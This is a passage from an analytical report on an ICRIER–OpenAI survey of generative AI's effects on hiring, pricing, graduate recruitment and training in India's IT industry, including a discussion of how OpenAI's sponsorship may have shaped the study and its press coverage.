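That 6% isn't enough to work out the elasticity, because some of the growth would have happened at the old prices. If lower prices caused all of it, the elasticity would be about 1.7. If they caused half, it would be about 0.9. Even if the whole saving reaches prices, the first value is above the break-even point and the second is below it. Weak economies abroad and high energy prices also held demand down, so the response to lower prices could be stronger than it looks. Acquisitions could make the response look stronger than it is,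 because they add revenue without adding demand. Infosys has cut its forecast for FY27 growth to 1–2%, and Kotak had estimated that acquisitions would contribute 1.7 points. If that estimate still holds, the forecast implies anything from a 0.7% fall to a 0.3% rise in revenue from Infosys's existing business.

Growth at smaller rivals can be misleading in the same way. Revenue rose by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge in April–June 2026, while Ishwarbharath and colleagues report growth of 1–3% at four of the giants. Part of that difference is business that smaller firms won from larger ones, which adds nothing to total demand. The brokerage CLSA, in Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026), finds the healthy growth in order books reassuring, but attributes some of it to vendor-consolidation deals, in which a client gives one supplier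 the work that several used to share.

### Is AI bringing in new work?

TCS reports annualised AI revenue of $3.1 billion, more than 10% of its total. Infosys reports 10.5%, up 29% in one quarter. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the companies define AI revenue differently, so the figures aren't comparable. They are also easy to misread as pure growth.

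Infosys's total revenue grew by only 1.2% in the quarter when its AI revenue grew by 29%. If total revenue was 100 in the previous quarter, it rose to 101.2, while AI revenue rose from about 8.2 to 10.6. Other revenue therefore fell from about 91.8 to 90.6, or 1.3% in three months. Some of that fall could be relabelling, because a maintenance contract that Infosys now delivers with AI may have moved from one category to the other. Either way, about half of the new AI revenue replaced revenue that Infosys already had.

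TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that new work has so far made up for AI's downward pressure on revenue, and that growth depends on how far the company can stay ahead of that pressure. HCLTech said much the same in October. But ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) describes most AI projects as short-term, so vendors have to keep replacing them, whereas traditional maintenance contracts bring in money for years.

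The brokerages mostly agree with the study on the direction but disagree with one another on the timing. Nomura thinks the pressure on prices could start to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. Systematix thinks the pressure could intensify as AI models improve, before new demand outpaces it in the long term. CLSA expects AI-related volumes to outweigh the price cuts by FY30. If CLSA is right, the study's medium run is still more than two years away. These are forecasts of revenue, which can recover even if jobs don't, provided revenue per employee keeps rising, as CLSA says it is.

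Evidence from the client side is less encouraging. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, a Microsoft platform for managing code. The firms' contract reviews followed schedules set before Microsoft launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, and firms were more likely to adopt it at a review. The researchers could therefore compare firms with earlier and later reviews, largely avoiding the problem that fast-growing firms adopt AI sooner. (Dillon works at Microsoft.)

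Their estimate is the net result of two effects the study describes. Producing more software raises the need for labour, and higher productivity lowers it. After a year, adoption had cut technical hiring by 29% among firms that adopted because of a review, from roughly 55 people a quarter to 39. It had no detectable effect on departures or on total technical headcount. So any income effect was too weak to keep hiring up in the first year, although Raymond and Dillon stress that this is an early adjustment and could change in either direction. They found no shift in hiring towards India. If anything, hiring slowed slightly more in India than in the firms' home countries.

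### Do the study's own exceptions apply?

Mishra and colleagues name several conditions under which their argument could fail, including monopoly. A firm without competitors can keep the savings as profit, so prices don't fall and demand doesn't grow. Indian IT vendors, however, face strong competition. Jimit Arora, who runs the research firm Everest Group, described "a desperate market for the service providers" in the article by Ishwarbharath and colleagues. Venu Lambu, who heads the IT company LTM, said competition had pushed prices on traditional large deals to a level that is becoming "a bit unmanageable", according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

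Vendors keep part of the saving in some contracts. People familiar with a deal between Cognizant and Daimler Truck told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that the two companies split the savings from AI, which is close to the "half" column of the table. The steady margins at the top five also suggest that costs have fallen about as fast as prices, though companies cut costs in other ways too. The monopoly risk may be greater among the few companies that supply the AI models, which could raise their own prices and keep the saving before it reaches clients. Systematix reports that the cost of using the models is currently falling.

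Another exception is very rapid adoption, which the authors think more likely in rich countries with high wages. Speed matters because a firm can stop hiring at once, while clients need time to plan and pay for new projects. Suppose elasticity is 1.5, firms pass the whole saving on in lower prices, and clients respond to each price cut over three years, raising demand by the same percentage each year. After a single 25% productivity gain, employment is 11% below its starting level in the first year, back at that level in the second and 12% above it in the third. If productivity rises by 25% every year, employment stays 11% down for two years and recovers only in the third. If the gains accelerate from 25% to 56% to 144%, employment is down 28% by the third year and still falling, even though demand is elastic enough for an eventual recovery.

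Companies in the clients' countries have adopted AI quickly. Raymond and Dillon studied a sample of firms all headquartered in the Americas or Europe, and 62% of them had adopted Copilot by mid-2025, two and a half years after its launch for businesses. The ICRIER–OpenAI study treats fast adoption abroad as a risk for workers in other countries, but the companies adopting AI are also the ones that buy Indian IT services.

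### How far has AI advanced since the survey?

As a last exception, Mishra and colleagues write that many of their conclusions would need reassessment if generative AI "evolves dramatically", or if firms deploy artificial general intelligence and capable humanoid robots at scale.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. When ICRIER's survey closed in January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours on software tasks, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also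 found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown about sevenfold in the ten months after the survey.

The exact lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the measured human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

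An AI model with a 27-hour time horizon may still be unable to do some three-day jobs at an IT firm. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on real research work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. But much of what Indian vendors sell, such as testing code against a specification or moving an application to a new system, is closer to METR's checkable tasks than to open-ended research. Working out what a client wants, or why a 20-year-old billing system keeps failing, is less like those checkable tasks.

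The study sets no threshold for "dramatically", but AI's progress from tasks of about five hours to tasks of about 27 hours in ten months seems to meet it for software work. Firms have not deployed at scale either humanoid robots or AI that can replace people in most jobs, so the other part of the condition remains unmet. By the study's own terms, its conclusions about software jobs are due for reassessment, though they aren't necessarily wrong. More capable AI makes software cheaper, which strengthens the income effect, but it also reduces the share of any new project that needs people. Respondents in the winter of 2025–26 described their experience with much weaker tools, so their answers can't show which effect is now larger.

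## What do the findings mean for graduates and for staff training?

Even if growing demand creates as many jobs as AI removes, the new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones. ICRIER asked respondents to describe in their own words which traditional roles or skills AI was phasing out or reducing in their industry, "not necessarily your organization". Mishra and colleagues sorted about 595 usable answers into themes, counting some answers under more than one.

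| Roles or skills in decline | Mentions | Published share | Share of the 595 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, clerical and back-office work | 227 | 32% | 38% |
| Manual software testing and quality assurance | 105 | 15% | 18% |
| Entry-level programming | 95 | 13% | 16% |
| Creative production and routine content | 73 | 10% | 12% |
| Customer support and telecalling | 60 | 8% | 10% |
| HR, administration and coordination | 52 | 7% | 9% |
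| Finance, accounting and legal | 51 | 7% | 9% |
| Routine IT operations and support | 50 | 7% | 8% |

Mishra and colleagues write that 32% of respondents cited data entry and clerical work, but their percentages are shares of the 713 mentions. About 38% of the people who gave a usable answer cited it.

The question was about the whole industry, so some answers may be hearsay, for example from managers who had read about the layoffs at TCS.

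Respondents reported both a decline in entry-level programming and rising demand for developers. These findings are compatible because the question about occupations didn't separate junior developers from senior ones. Firms may want fewer people to write routine code and more to design systems and check what AI has written, which would also fit with 55% of respondents reporting fewer entry-level staff.

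### Which skills do firms want?

ICRIER also listed 14 skills and asked respondents which ones AI had put in greater demand. They chose about four each. The most common choice by far was prompt engineering and generative AI (68%), followed by data analytics (36%) and data science and machine learning (35%). Programming was chosen by 32%, and running large language models by only 8%.

Prompt engineering means writing instructions that get good results from an AI model. The form gave ChatGPT and Copilot as examples, so a tick could mean anything from everyday use of a chatbot to building software around one. Everyday use is quick to learn. Applicants who lack that skill may soon struggle to get an interview, but it won't help anyone stand out once most applicants have it.

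The list shows how many firms want more of a skill, not how many jobs require it. Mathematics and statistics came tenth, with 24%, although Mishra and colleagues place statisticians and mathematicians among the occupations with high exposure and rising demand. Most IT firms probably employ few of them.

Another question asked how AI had changed the types of roles firms were hiring for. The most common answer, at 63%, was a shift towards people who combine AI or data skills with expertise in a domain, such as how banks settle payments. A shift towards domain experts only was reported by 33%, a shift towards AI and data experts only by 32%, and no major change by 4%.

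These shares add up to 132%, although the instruction on the printed form is to select one answer. The breakdown by firm size has the same problem, with totals from 115% to 137%, so the cause can't be a misprint in one chart. If the people who reported no major change ticked nothing else, between 16% and 32% of respondents must have ticked more than one box.

This makes the 63% hard to interpret, because the share who chose the combined option alone could be from 31% to 63%. If it was 63%, nearly a third of respondents ticked both "only" boxes, perhaps because their firms wanted some specialists of each kind. A graduate could then do well with either type of expertise. The combined option was clearly the favourite, but the survey doesn't show that most firms now insist on both.

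If a firm requires both AI skills and domain knowledge, few new graduates will qualify. Students can practise with AI tools at university, but people mostly learn how a bank's systems work by working on them.

### How many graduates are firms recruiting?

Graduate recruitment was weak when the survey closed. Kamal Karanth, co-founder of the staffing firm Xpheno, said in Business Today (2026) that demand for entry-level staff had been low since 2023. In January he put active demand at under 50,000 openings across all sectors in India, with less than a third of them in technology. That is fewer than about 17,000 technology openings at one moment, not over a whole year.

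Some of the largest companies have recruited more since then. HCLTech hired 6,136 freshers between July and September 2026, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter and 1,712 in the one before, according to Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Its half-year total of 7,192 is close to the roughly 7,800 that Analytics India Magazine gives for all of FY25.

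TCS hired 10,000 freshers in the same quarter, Dhruvaraj reports, compared with 42,000 in all of FY25. Infosys reportedly met its target of 20,000 for FY26, and Outlook Business expects a similar target for FY27. Intakes vary so much from quarter to quarter that multiplying the latest one by four would give a misleading annual estimate.

In late October, however, CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer graduates. HCLTech's intake looks healthy compared with FY25, but Business Today describes campus recruitment as far below its level in the boom years. A student who chose a computing degree in 2022 because of the boom is graduating into a much smaller market, even if it has improved since January.

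The workforce is also getting older. Outlook Business reports that people under 30 made up about 48% of TCS's staff in FY25, the lowest share since FY22. At Infosys, people aged 30 and below always made up at least two-thirds of the workforce until FY18. Smaller graduate intakes would have this effect. The change at Infosys began well before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it.

Phil Fersht, head of the consultancy HFS Research, expects the industry's pyramid of many juniors under a few seniors to "flatten considerably" over the next three to five years. He thinks companies will recruit fewer people for generic work and more graduates who combine AI literacy with business knowledge or a speciality such as cybersecurity.

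Graduates who miss out on IT jobs face a difficult market elsewhere. *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026) cites government figures that put unemployment at 11.2% among Indian graduates, compared with 3.1% for the whole workforce.

### How will juniors become seniors?

Fewer junior posts could also cause trouble for the firms themselves. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a white paper that IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI released in October 2026, says that junior roles "have historically functioned as an apprenticeship" (quoted in Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India*, 2026). Each routine task is worth little, but together they teach the judgement that a senior job requires.

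Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, a Japanese blog post summarising a report in The Hindu, lists password resets, basic contract checks and routine coding as examples. A new developer who fixes a hundred small bugs learns how large systems tend to fail. If AI fixes the bugs, the client is just as happy, but the developer learns much less.

Suppose a firm recruits 1,000 graduates a year and 13% of those remaining leave each year. After five years, about 500 are left to move into senior posts. If the firm cuts its intake to 400, it saves money immediately but has only about 200 candidates five years later. It can hire experienced people from its rivals, unless they made the same cut. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and if they all do, the whole industry can end up short of experienced staff. Experts who spoke to CNA warned of such a shortage.

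If graduates take about three years to reach mid-level, the smaller intakes that began in 2023 are only now reaching it. There is little sign of a general shortage yet. Experts still saw weak demand and subdued hiring in October, according to Business Standard.

The shortage may never come if AI learns to do senior work too. Firms would then need fewer experienced people in 2031, so having hired few graduates in 2026 would cause them no difficulty, though the graduates they turned away would be no better off. The worst outcome for firms would be if AI took over junior work and then stalled for a decade before it could do senior work. That doesn't look like the most likely outcome, given how quickly AI is improving at software tasks, but a firm that assumes it won't happen and is wrong will need a long time to correct the mistake.

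AI has so far taken over only part of entry-level work. People Matters' *37% of entry-level tasks in India already performed by AI* takes its figure from a study by Cognizant and Pearson, which put the global average at 33%. Cognizant sells AI services and Pearson sells training, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

### Would redesigned junior jobs help?

One remedy is to change what juniors do. According to Deshmukh, the white paper suggests they could supervise AI and correct its mistakes instead of doing routine work themselves. Wadhwani Foundation's *AI Is Changing Entry-Level Work. What Happens to the First Job?* likewise urges employers to redesign first jobs around "higher-value learning".

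People used to gain judgement by writing tests, and a junior needs some of that judgement to notice when an AI-written test misses an important case. Firms could address this by having juniors do some tasks by hand first, but they can't bill a client for that time. On the other hand, a junior who reviews AI's work with a good mentor might see more kinds of problem in a month than in half a year of fixing bugs.

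Making junior jobs better also doesn't guarantee that there will be more of them. If one junior with AI can handle the work of five, a firm can redesign the job well and still train only a fifth as many people. According to Deshmukh, the white paper leaves open whether firms will rebuild the career ladder or hire fewer juniors.

The white paper shows that employers are redesigning jobs. According to Prokerala, it reports that every job in its sample had changed in some way and that none had simply disappeared. The sample ranges from software engineering to sanitation. But the paper presents its framework as hypotheses for later research to test, and lists career development among the subjects that need more study. It therefore makes a good case for trying redesigned junior jobs, but doesn't establish that people who start in them become competent seniors.

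AI has also created some new roles, such as specialists who handle cases an AI system can't resolve. Deshmukh adds that existing surveys don't track whether these are steady jobs or piecework.

### How much training do firms give?

The other remedy, retraining, mainly helps people who already have jobs. ICRIER asked what share of the workforce had received AI-related training in the past 12 months.

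| Share of staff trained | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Under 10% | 39% |
| 10–25% | 48% |
| 26–50% | 7% |
| Over 50% | 4% |

These bands imply that the average firm trained between 9% and 23% of its staff, or about 16% if firms typically fell in the middle of their band. At that rate, training everyone once would take about six years, and an AI course from six years ago would be of little use today.

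The form doesn't define training, so a lunchtime webinar counts as much as a three-month course. Many employees also teach themselves, so the low figures don't mean that few of them use AI.

Training seems to have spread further than general support for AI. Only 51% of respondents said their organisation was creating awareness and providing support for adopting AI, while 38% said it planned to and 11% said it didn't. But only 2% said their organisation had trained nobody, so at least 47% of the organisations must have trained some staff without offering that wider support. Their training may have gone to a few specialists.

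Mishra and colleagues observe that firms are training people in the skills they most want. Prompt engineering and generative AI again rank first, at 67%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because respondents were invited to reuse the options from the earlier question about skills in demand.

### What is holding training back?

The survey form lists six obstacles to adapting the workforce to AI:

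| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Not finding enough people with the necessary talent and skills | 70% |
| High cost and uncertain return | 68% |
| Ethical, legal and reputational risks | 59% |
| Lack of organisational readiness and culture | 44% |
| Lack of good data for training models | 33% |
| Lack of government strategy, direction and support | 19% |

Mishra and colleagues describe the first obstacle as a shortage of trainers, and repeat this in their summary. But the option on the form doesn't mention trainers, and most respondents probably took it to mean workers. This matters for policy because a government could fund trainers fairly quickly, while a shortage of skilled workers is harder to fix, especially if the missing skills are ones people learn in junior jobs.

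The last figure is also uncertain, because the chart gives 19% and the text gives 35%. The chart is probably right, since the text describes this share as "smaller" than those for the other obstacles, and 35% would be larger than the share for lack of good data.

Cost and uncertain return are familiar problems with training. A firm that pays for a course loses the benefit if the employee leaves for a rival, so firms tend to train less than would be good for the industry. Economists often recommend subsidies in such cases, but only 33% of respondents wanted subsidies and financial support from government or industry bodies. More wanted help with training current staff (54%) or changes to education (42%).

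The most common requests were "policy" (70%) and "regulation" (65%). Mishra and colleagues interpret these as a wish for a stable policy and regulatory environment. But the form offered only the single words, so a manager who wanted stricter rules on AI and one who wanted none would both have ticked "regulation".

The authors also conclude from the obstacles that there is "limited scope for governmental support". This seems to conflict with the finding that 54% wanted help with training, although some of them may have meant help from Nasscom rather than the government.

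NITI Aayog sees a larger role for the state and proposes an India AI Talent Mission that would teach AI at every level of education, attract skilled people from abroad and retrain the current workforce on a large scale. This is a plan, so it doesn't show whether retraining on that scale would work.

The ICRIER survey also does not show whether training helps, although Mishra and colleagues use it to argue for urgent upskilling. They could use the answers they already have to check whether firms that trained more of their staff were more likely to report higher output or to expect a larger workforce. A positive result would not by itself show that training helps, because firms that are doing well can afford more of it. But if firms that trained a quarter of their staff were doing no better than firms that trained almost nobody, the case for simply expanding today's courses would be much weaker.

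## Does OpenAI's support affect how far the result can be trusted?

OpenAI sells AI tools to the kind of company the study surveyed. Mishra and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the idea for the study came out of discussions in January 2025 with OpenAI's Pragya Misra and its chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. They also thank several of Chatterji's colleagues, including Sam Asher, who had an advisory role. The "ICRIER-OpenAI survey" is listed as the source for some of the charts.

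The authors thank OpenAI for its "support" but don't explain whether that meant money, staff time or both, and they give no sum. They don't mention whether OpenAI could review the text before publication, or whether ICRIER was free to publish whatever it found. They also don't offer the survey data to other researchers.

The study carries ICRIER's disclaimer on sponsors, which attributes the opinions to the authors alone and describes ICRIER's dealings with sponsors as open and independent. ICRIER also promises not to accept corporate money with a mandate outside its research agenda or research a sponsor's specific products. These rules are sensible, but a sponsor could suggest a topic and comment on a draft without breaking them.

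OpenAI has been more open about its support for other research in India. Rajan (2025), in *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator in India*, reported that OpenAI was giving $500,000 for a collaboration with IIT Madras on AI and learning. Indian law may require ICRIER to disclose OpenAI's support. According to the Press Information Bureau, organisations that receive foreign contributions must disclose the donors, amounts and purposes, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's support counts as a foreign contribution.

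Respondents may not have known that OpenAI supported the study, since the questionnaire's printed introduction names only ICRIER. That probably made their answers more reliable, because they had no sponsor to please. But some managers may also have unknowingly helped with a project backed by one of their suppliers.

### What part did the IT industry play?

The advisers on the pilot survey came from Nasscom, HCLTech, Infosys and Tech Mahindra, as well as the outsourcing company Genpact, the health app Healthify and the training company Upgrad. Mishra and colleagues also thank Pramod Bhasin for arranging discussions with "key industry stakeholders". Bhasin founded Genpact, and the press release carried by Analytics Insight names him as ICRIER's chairperson, which the acknowledgements don't mention.

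Researchers have to talk to people in the industry to write a usable questionnaire, and these advisers probably improved it. But large IT employers have their own reasons to prefer some questions to others. A company that is quietly shrinking would rather report that hiring has "decreased" than say how many people it has dismissed. Still, there is no evidence that any adviser asked the researchers to leave out a question about layoffs.

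One adviser's employer, HCLTech, was already in business with OpenAI. Free Malaysia Today's *HCLTech, OpenAI join forces to drive enterprise-scale AI adoption* (2025) reported in July 2025, four months before the survey began, that HCLTech had become one of OpenAI's first strategic services partners. The company planned to build OpenAI's models into what it sells and to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise. Infosys (2026) announced a similar collaboration in April 2026, after the study came out.

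### How does the press release differ from the study?

| Subject | Press release | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | "Modest moderation", with no percentage | "Modest, broad-based moderation"; 65% of respondents report a decrease |
| Mid-level staff | "Stability" | 42% report an increase, 25% a decrease |
| The 3.5 to 1 productivity ratio | Counts divisions with "stable or reduced" teams | Counts only divisions with smaller teams |
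| Output and jobs | More output "without corresponding reductions in employment" | No "commensurate job losses" in core technical divisions; average team size down in all ten divisions |
| Next two years | No survey figures; net job growth likely in the medium to long term | 28% expect a larger workforce, 27% a smaller one, 44% no major change |
| Limits of the sample | Not mentioned | "Not fully representative of the entire sector" |

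The release is more positive than the study on most of these points, and the fourth row is the most misleading. The release bases its claim about employment on the finding that nearly a third of divisions had higher output and lower costs, but that finding contains no information about jobs. The productivity ratio does reflect changes in jobs, but the gains it counts are in teams that shrank.

The release is also selective about causes. It says the hiring slowdown "cannot be attributed to AI adoption alone", which is true, but attributes the growth in output to AI without a similar caveat. The survey gives more reason for caution about output than about hiring, because the hiring question named AI as the cause and the output question didn't.

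In one place, the release's wording is more accurate than the study's. The release refers to jobs "commonly perceived as most exposed" to AI, while the study's summary calls the same jobs "most exposed", even though the exposure ratings are respondents' opinions.

The study's own executive summary leaves out the 65%, as the press release does, so OpenAI's publicists may not be to blame for the omission. The summary gives percentages for skills, training and expectations, but describes the fall in hiring only as "a moderation". The word "modest" also comes from the study. The release names no author, but it gives an ICRIER email address for media enquiries, and most of its emphasis was already in the study's summary.

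### What did news reports make of it?

A reporter who relied on the release could not have known that 65% of respondents reported less hiring. Many reports seem to have relied on it. SightsIn Plus, a site for human resources managers, and the newspaper Greater Kashmir both repeat its rounded figure of 650 firms.

Small changes in wording then gave news stories different explanations for the hiring slowdown. India TV (2026) and the agency story in Bernama open by stating that AI adoption has led firms to moderate hiring, without the release's caution about other causes. SightsIn Plus instead reports that the researchers attribute the slowdown "more to post-pandemic adjustments than AI alone", although neither the release nor the study compares the size of the two causes.

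The release describes the study as "one of the most comprehensive" firm-level assessments of generative AI adoption in India. An opinion article in Greater Kashmir went further, calling it "the most comprehensive study to date" on AI's impact on the country's workforce, although the study covers only one industry.

DQIndia's *AI and Jobs in India* quotes Chatterji's comment that AI "appears to be complementing human talent" and takes it to imply that AI won't replace workers wholesale in the near future. The article's readers therefore get an interpretation of the evidence from the chief economist of OpenAI, which supported the study.

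Bernama, India TV and Greater Kashmir all disclose OpenAI's support, and *Is AI causing mass job loss in Indian IT sector* calls the study "OpenAI-backed". But readers can know who supported the study without knowing which of its results the announcement left out.

### What does OpenAI stand to gain in India?

India is a very large market for OpenAI. On 18 February 2026, four days after ICRIER published the study, OpenAI (2026) launched its OpenAI for India programme and said ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users there. By November, India had more weekly users than any other country, and twice as many as in January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Most of the commercial value is still to come. OpenAI's managing director in India, Prabhjeet Singh, described turning users into paying subscribers as a challenge.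 The company is also bringing advertising to Indian users of ChatGPT's free and Go tiers, according to Gupta's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026).

The IT industry is an especially important customer for OpenAI. According to the February announcement, the Tata Group plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS. TCS also intends to use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, across its software teams. In return, OpenAI will be the first customer of TCS's new data centre business, beginning with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt.

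Deals like these are easier to make if people don't expect them to lead to job losses. A government that feared mass unemployment might restrict the use of AI, and employees who feared for their jobs might resist it. The ICRIER form lists employee resistance as an example of poor organisational readiness, which 44% of respondents named as an obstacle.

But OpenAI would not have gained from a finding that AI has no effect on staffing. Many companies buy AI to get more work from each employee, and a survey that found no productivity gain would give them less reason to buy it. The most useful result for OpenAI is that AI raises output a good deal and few people lose their jobs. The release's subtitle describes nearly that result, with AI "amplifying output" and "not triggering mass lay-off".

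The study's call for more training also serves OpenAI's interests. Only 4% of firms have trained more than half their staff, which Chatterji calls "a huge opportunity for growth" in the release. Four days after the release, OpenAI announced that it would expand its AI certifications in India, with TCS as the first participant outside the United States. Upgrad also sells this kind of training, and its Srikanth Iyengar advised on the pilot. The advice may still be good, but several of the organisations involved would benefit if firms followed it.

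### Has OpenAI held back unwelcome research?

Two months before the study came out, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises the article, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension on its economic research team between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* adds that Wired had four sources, and that an outside economist who had worked with OpenAI accused the company of increasingly publishing work that flattered its technology.

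OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covers disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". Taking agency could mean publishing bad news alongside proposals for dealing with it, or withholding the news until there are proposals.

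The dispute concerns OpenAI's own employees, and none of the study's five authors works there. But Chatterji, who runs the team that Cunningham left, took part in the discussions that led to the ICRIER study. He reports to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is best known for political communications and damage control.

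OpenAI has since published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which sorts 921 American occupations, with 148 million jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. This is some evidence against the claim that the company won't discuss job losses. On the same page, OpenAI also emphasises that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern", which is close to the message of the Indian study.

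Even if Wired's sources were right, OpenAI could give the public a skewed picture without altering anyone's results. Suppose a company supports five honest studies, three reassuring and two alarming, and promotes only the reassuring ones. Each study is sound, but readers who hear of only those three get the wrong impression of the evidence. There is no sign that OpenAI has dropped an alarming study by outsiders. Still, the risk of selective promotion is why it matters whether ICRIER had the right to publish a bad result, and why a simple statement that it did would be worth more than the general disclaimer.

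### What could the support have changed?

OpenAI's support probably didn't change the numbers. A separate survey firm, Eval 360, collected the answers, and Mishra and colleagues published many that are inconvenient for OpenAI. Besides the 65%, these include the 55% of respondents who reported fewer entry-level staff and the appendix that shows weaker results at large firms. They also published the full questionnaire, which lets anyone see that ICRIER didn't ask about layoffs, and authors who wanted to mislead would be unlikely to have done that.

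The choice of industry also counts in the researchers' favour. They expected Indian IT to show the highest risk of job displacement, so a sponsor who only wanted reassurance would have been safer funding a study of hotels or construction.

Company ties don't always produce flattering results. Research by Raymond and Dillon, who works at Microsoft, found that Microsoft's coding assistant had slowed hiring.

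The sponsor is more likely to have influenced the parts that involved judgement, such as what to ask, which results to put in the summary and what to call the study. In several of these cases, the authors chose the option that looks better for AI. They put the rising demand for jobs exposed to AI in the summary and the main rival explanation for it in a footnote. They also chose a forecast as the title, though one survey can't establish it.

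The authors may simply believe the claim in their title. Many economists do, for the historical reasons given in the study, and an unsponsored team with the same views might well have chosen the same title. The schedule could also explain some of the loose wording. Interviews continued into January, the authors thank Eval 360 for finishing "in record time", and the study was out by 14 February, just before the AI summit. That left a few weeks at most for analysis, writing and comments. The only people they thank for commenting on the draft are Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Shekhar Aiyar, who runs ICRIER.

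OpenAI's support is a good reason to read the tables before the summary and to give the title little weight, but a much weaker reason to doubt that 65% of respondents reported less hiring. The problems with that figure, such as the 10% response rate and the missing comparison group, would be just as serious whoever had paid for the survey.

### Which checks would help?

The quickest would be for ICRIER to publish its agreement with OpenAI, or at least the sum and the terms on review and publication.

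Access to the data would help more, but ICRIER promised respondents that it would not make company-level data public. Removing the names might not be enough to hide which firms took part. Only 25 respondents were in Jaipur, for example, and anyone who knew the local industry could probably identify a firm there from its size and line of business. ICRIER could instead publish more combined tables, or let outside economists analyse the answers under a confidentiality agreement. Those economists could then test whether the main results hold under other methods, such as giving increases and decreases in demand equal weight.

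For any future round, the researchers could pre-register their analysis by filing a public plan before they collect the data. The plan would set out how they will score the answers and which results will go in the summary. It could also define "large-scale job losses", for instance as a 5% fall in total headcount at the surveyed firms. The researchers could then report whether losses had reached that level, regardless of who funded the study.

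A team without industry funding could also repeat the survey, since the questionnaire is public. It could tell a random half of the respondents that an AI company had supported the original and see whether their answers differed from the other half's. But a new survey would describe a later period with much more capable AI, so a more negative result would not show that OpenAI's support had distorted the first one. Only a fresh analysis of the original 651 responses could separate OpenAI's influence from changes over time, though it could not cover questions that ICRIER did not ask.

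## What do official statistics and company headcounts show?

Records of employment and pay provide a check on the survey that doesn't depend on managers' impressions. Mishra and colleagues use the government's PLFS and a database of company accounts from the Centre for Monitoring the Indian Economy (CMIE), a private research firm.

In the PLFS, employment in computer programming, consultancy and related activities rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. Employment in information services rose from 731,000 to about 810,000. Combined employment grew by nearly 1.5 million, or about a third, in two years.

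Each PLFS round ran from July to June, so the later one ended in June 2024, 17 months before ICRIER's first interview. The figures can't show what happened to jobs as firms adopted the more capable AI tools of 2025. They show little even about the first wave of tools, because the authors compare only two rounds. The earlier round covers the height of the hiring boom, and employment could have peaked in late 2022 and been falling by 2024. Adding the government's 2022–23 round to the comparison would show whether growth continued after the release of ChatGPT.

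An increase of a third also looks too large. Nasscom's estimates for about the same period add up to fewer than 500,000 new jobs: a quarter of FY22's 500,000, about 290,000 in FY23 and most of FY24's 60,000. A household survey covers freelancers and workers at very small firms, whom a trade association may miss, but it would be surprising if they accounted for a million new jobs while the largest employers were shrinking. Both sources do show that employment rose.

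### How reliable are the occupation figures?

Mishra and colleagues also break the PLFS figures down by occupation. They report that IT managers and technicians declined and that software and application developers and analysts were the only occupation to grow, which fits the strong demand for developers in their survey. But their chart shows four increases across the two industries, and one occupation can account for at most two. Sales, marketing and public relations staff seem to have grown as well.

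These changes are also less certain than the totals. According to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026), the survey covered about 102,000 households a year until the end of 2024. Those households probably included around 190,000 workers (our estimate, from the number of workers per household in 2025). Information services employed about one Indian worker in 800, so the figures for the whole category are based on a few hundred people. The category's 11% growth could easily be due to chance, and some occupations within it may have had only a handful of respondents.

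### Do newer official figures help?

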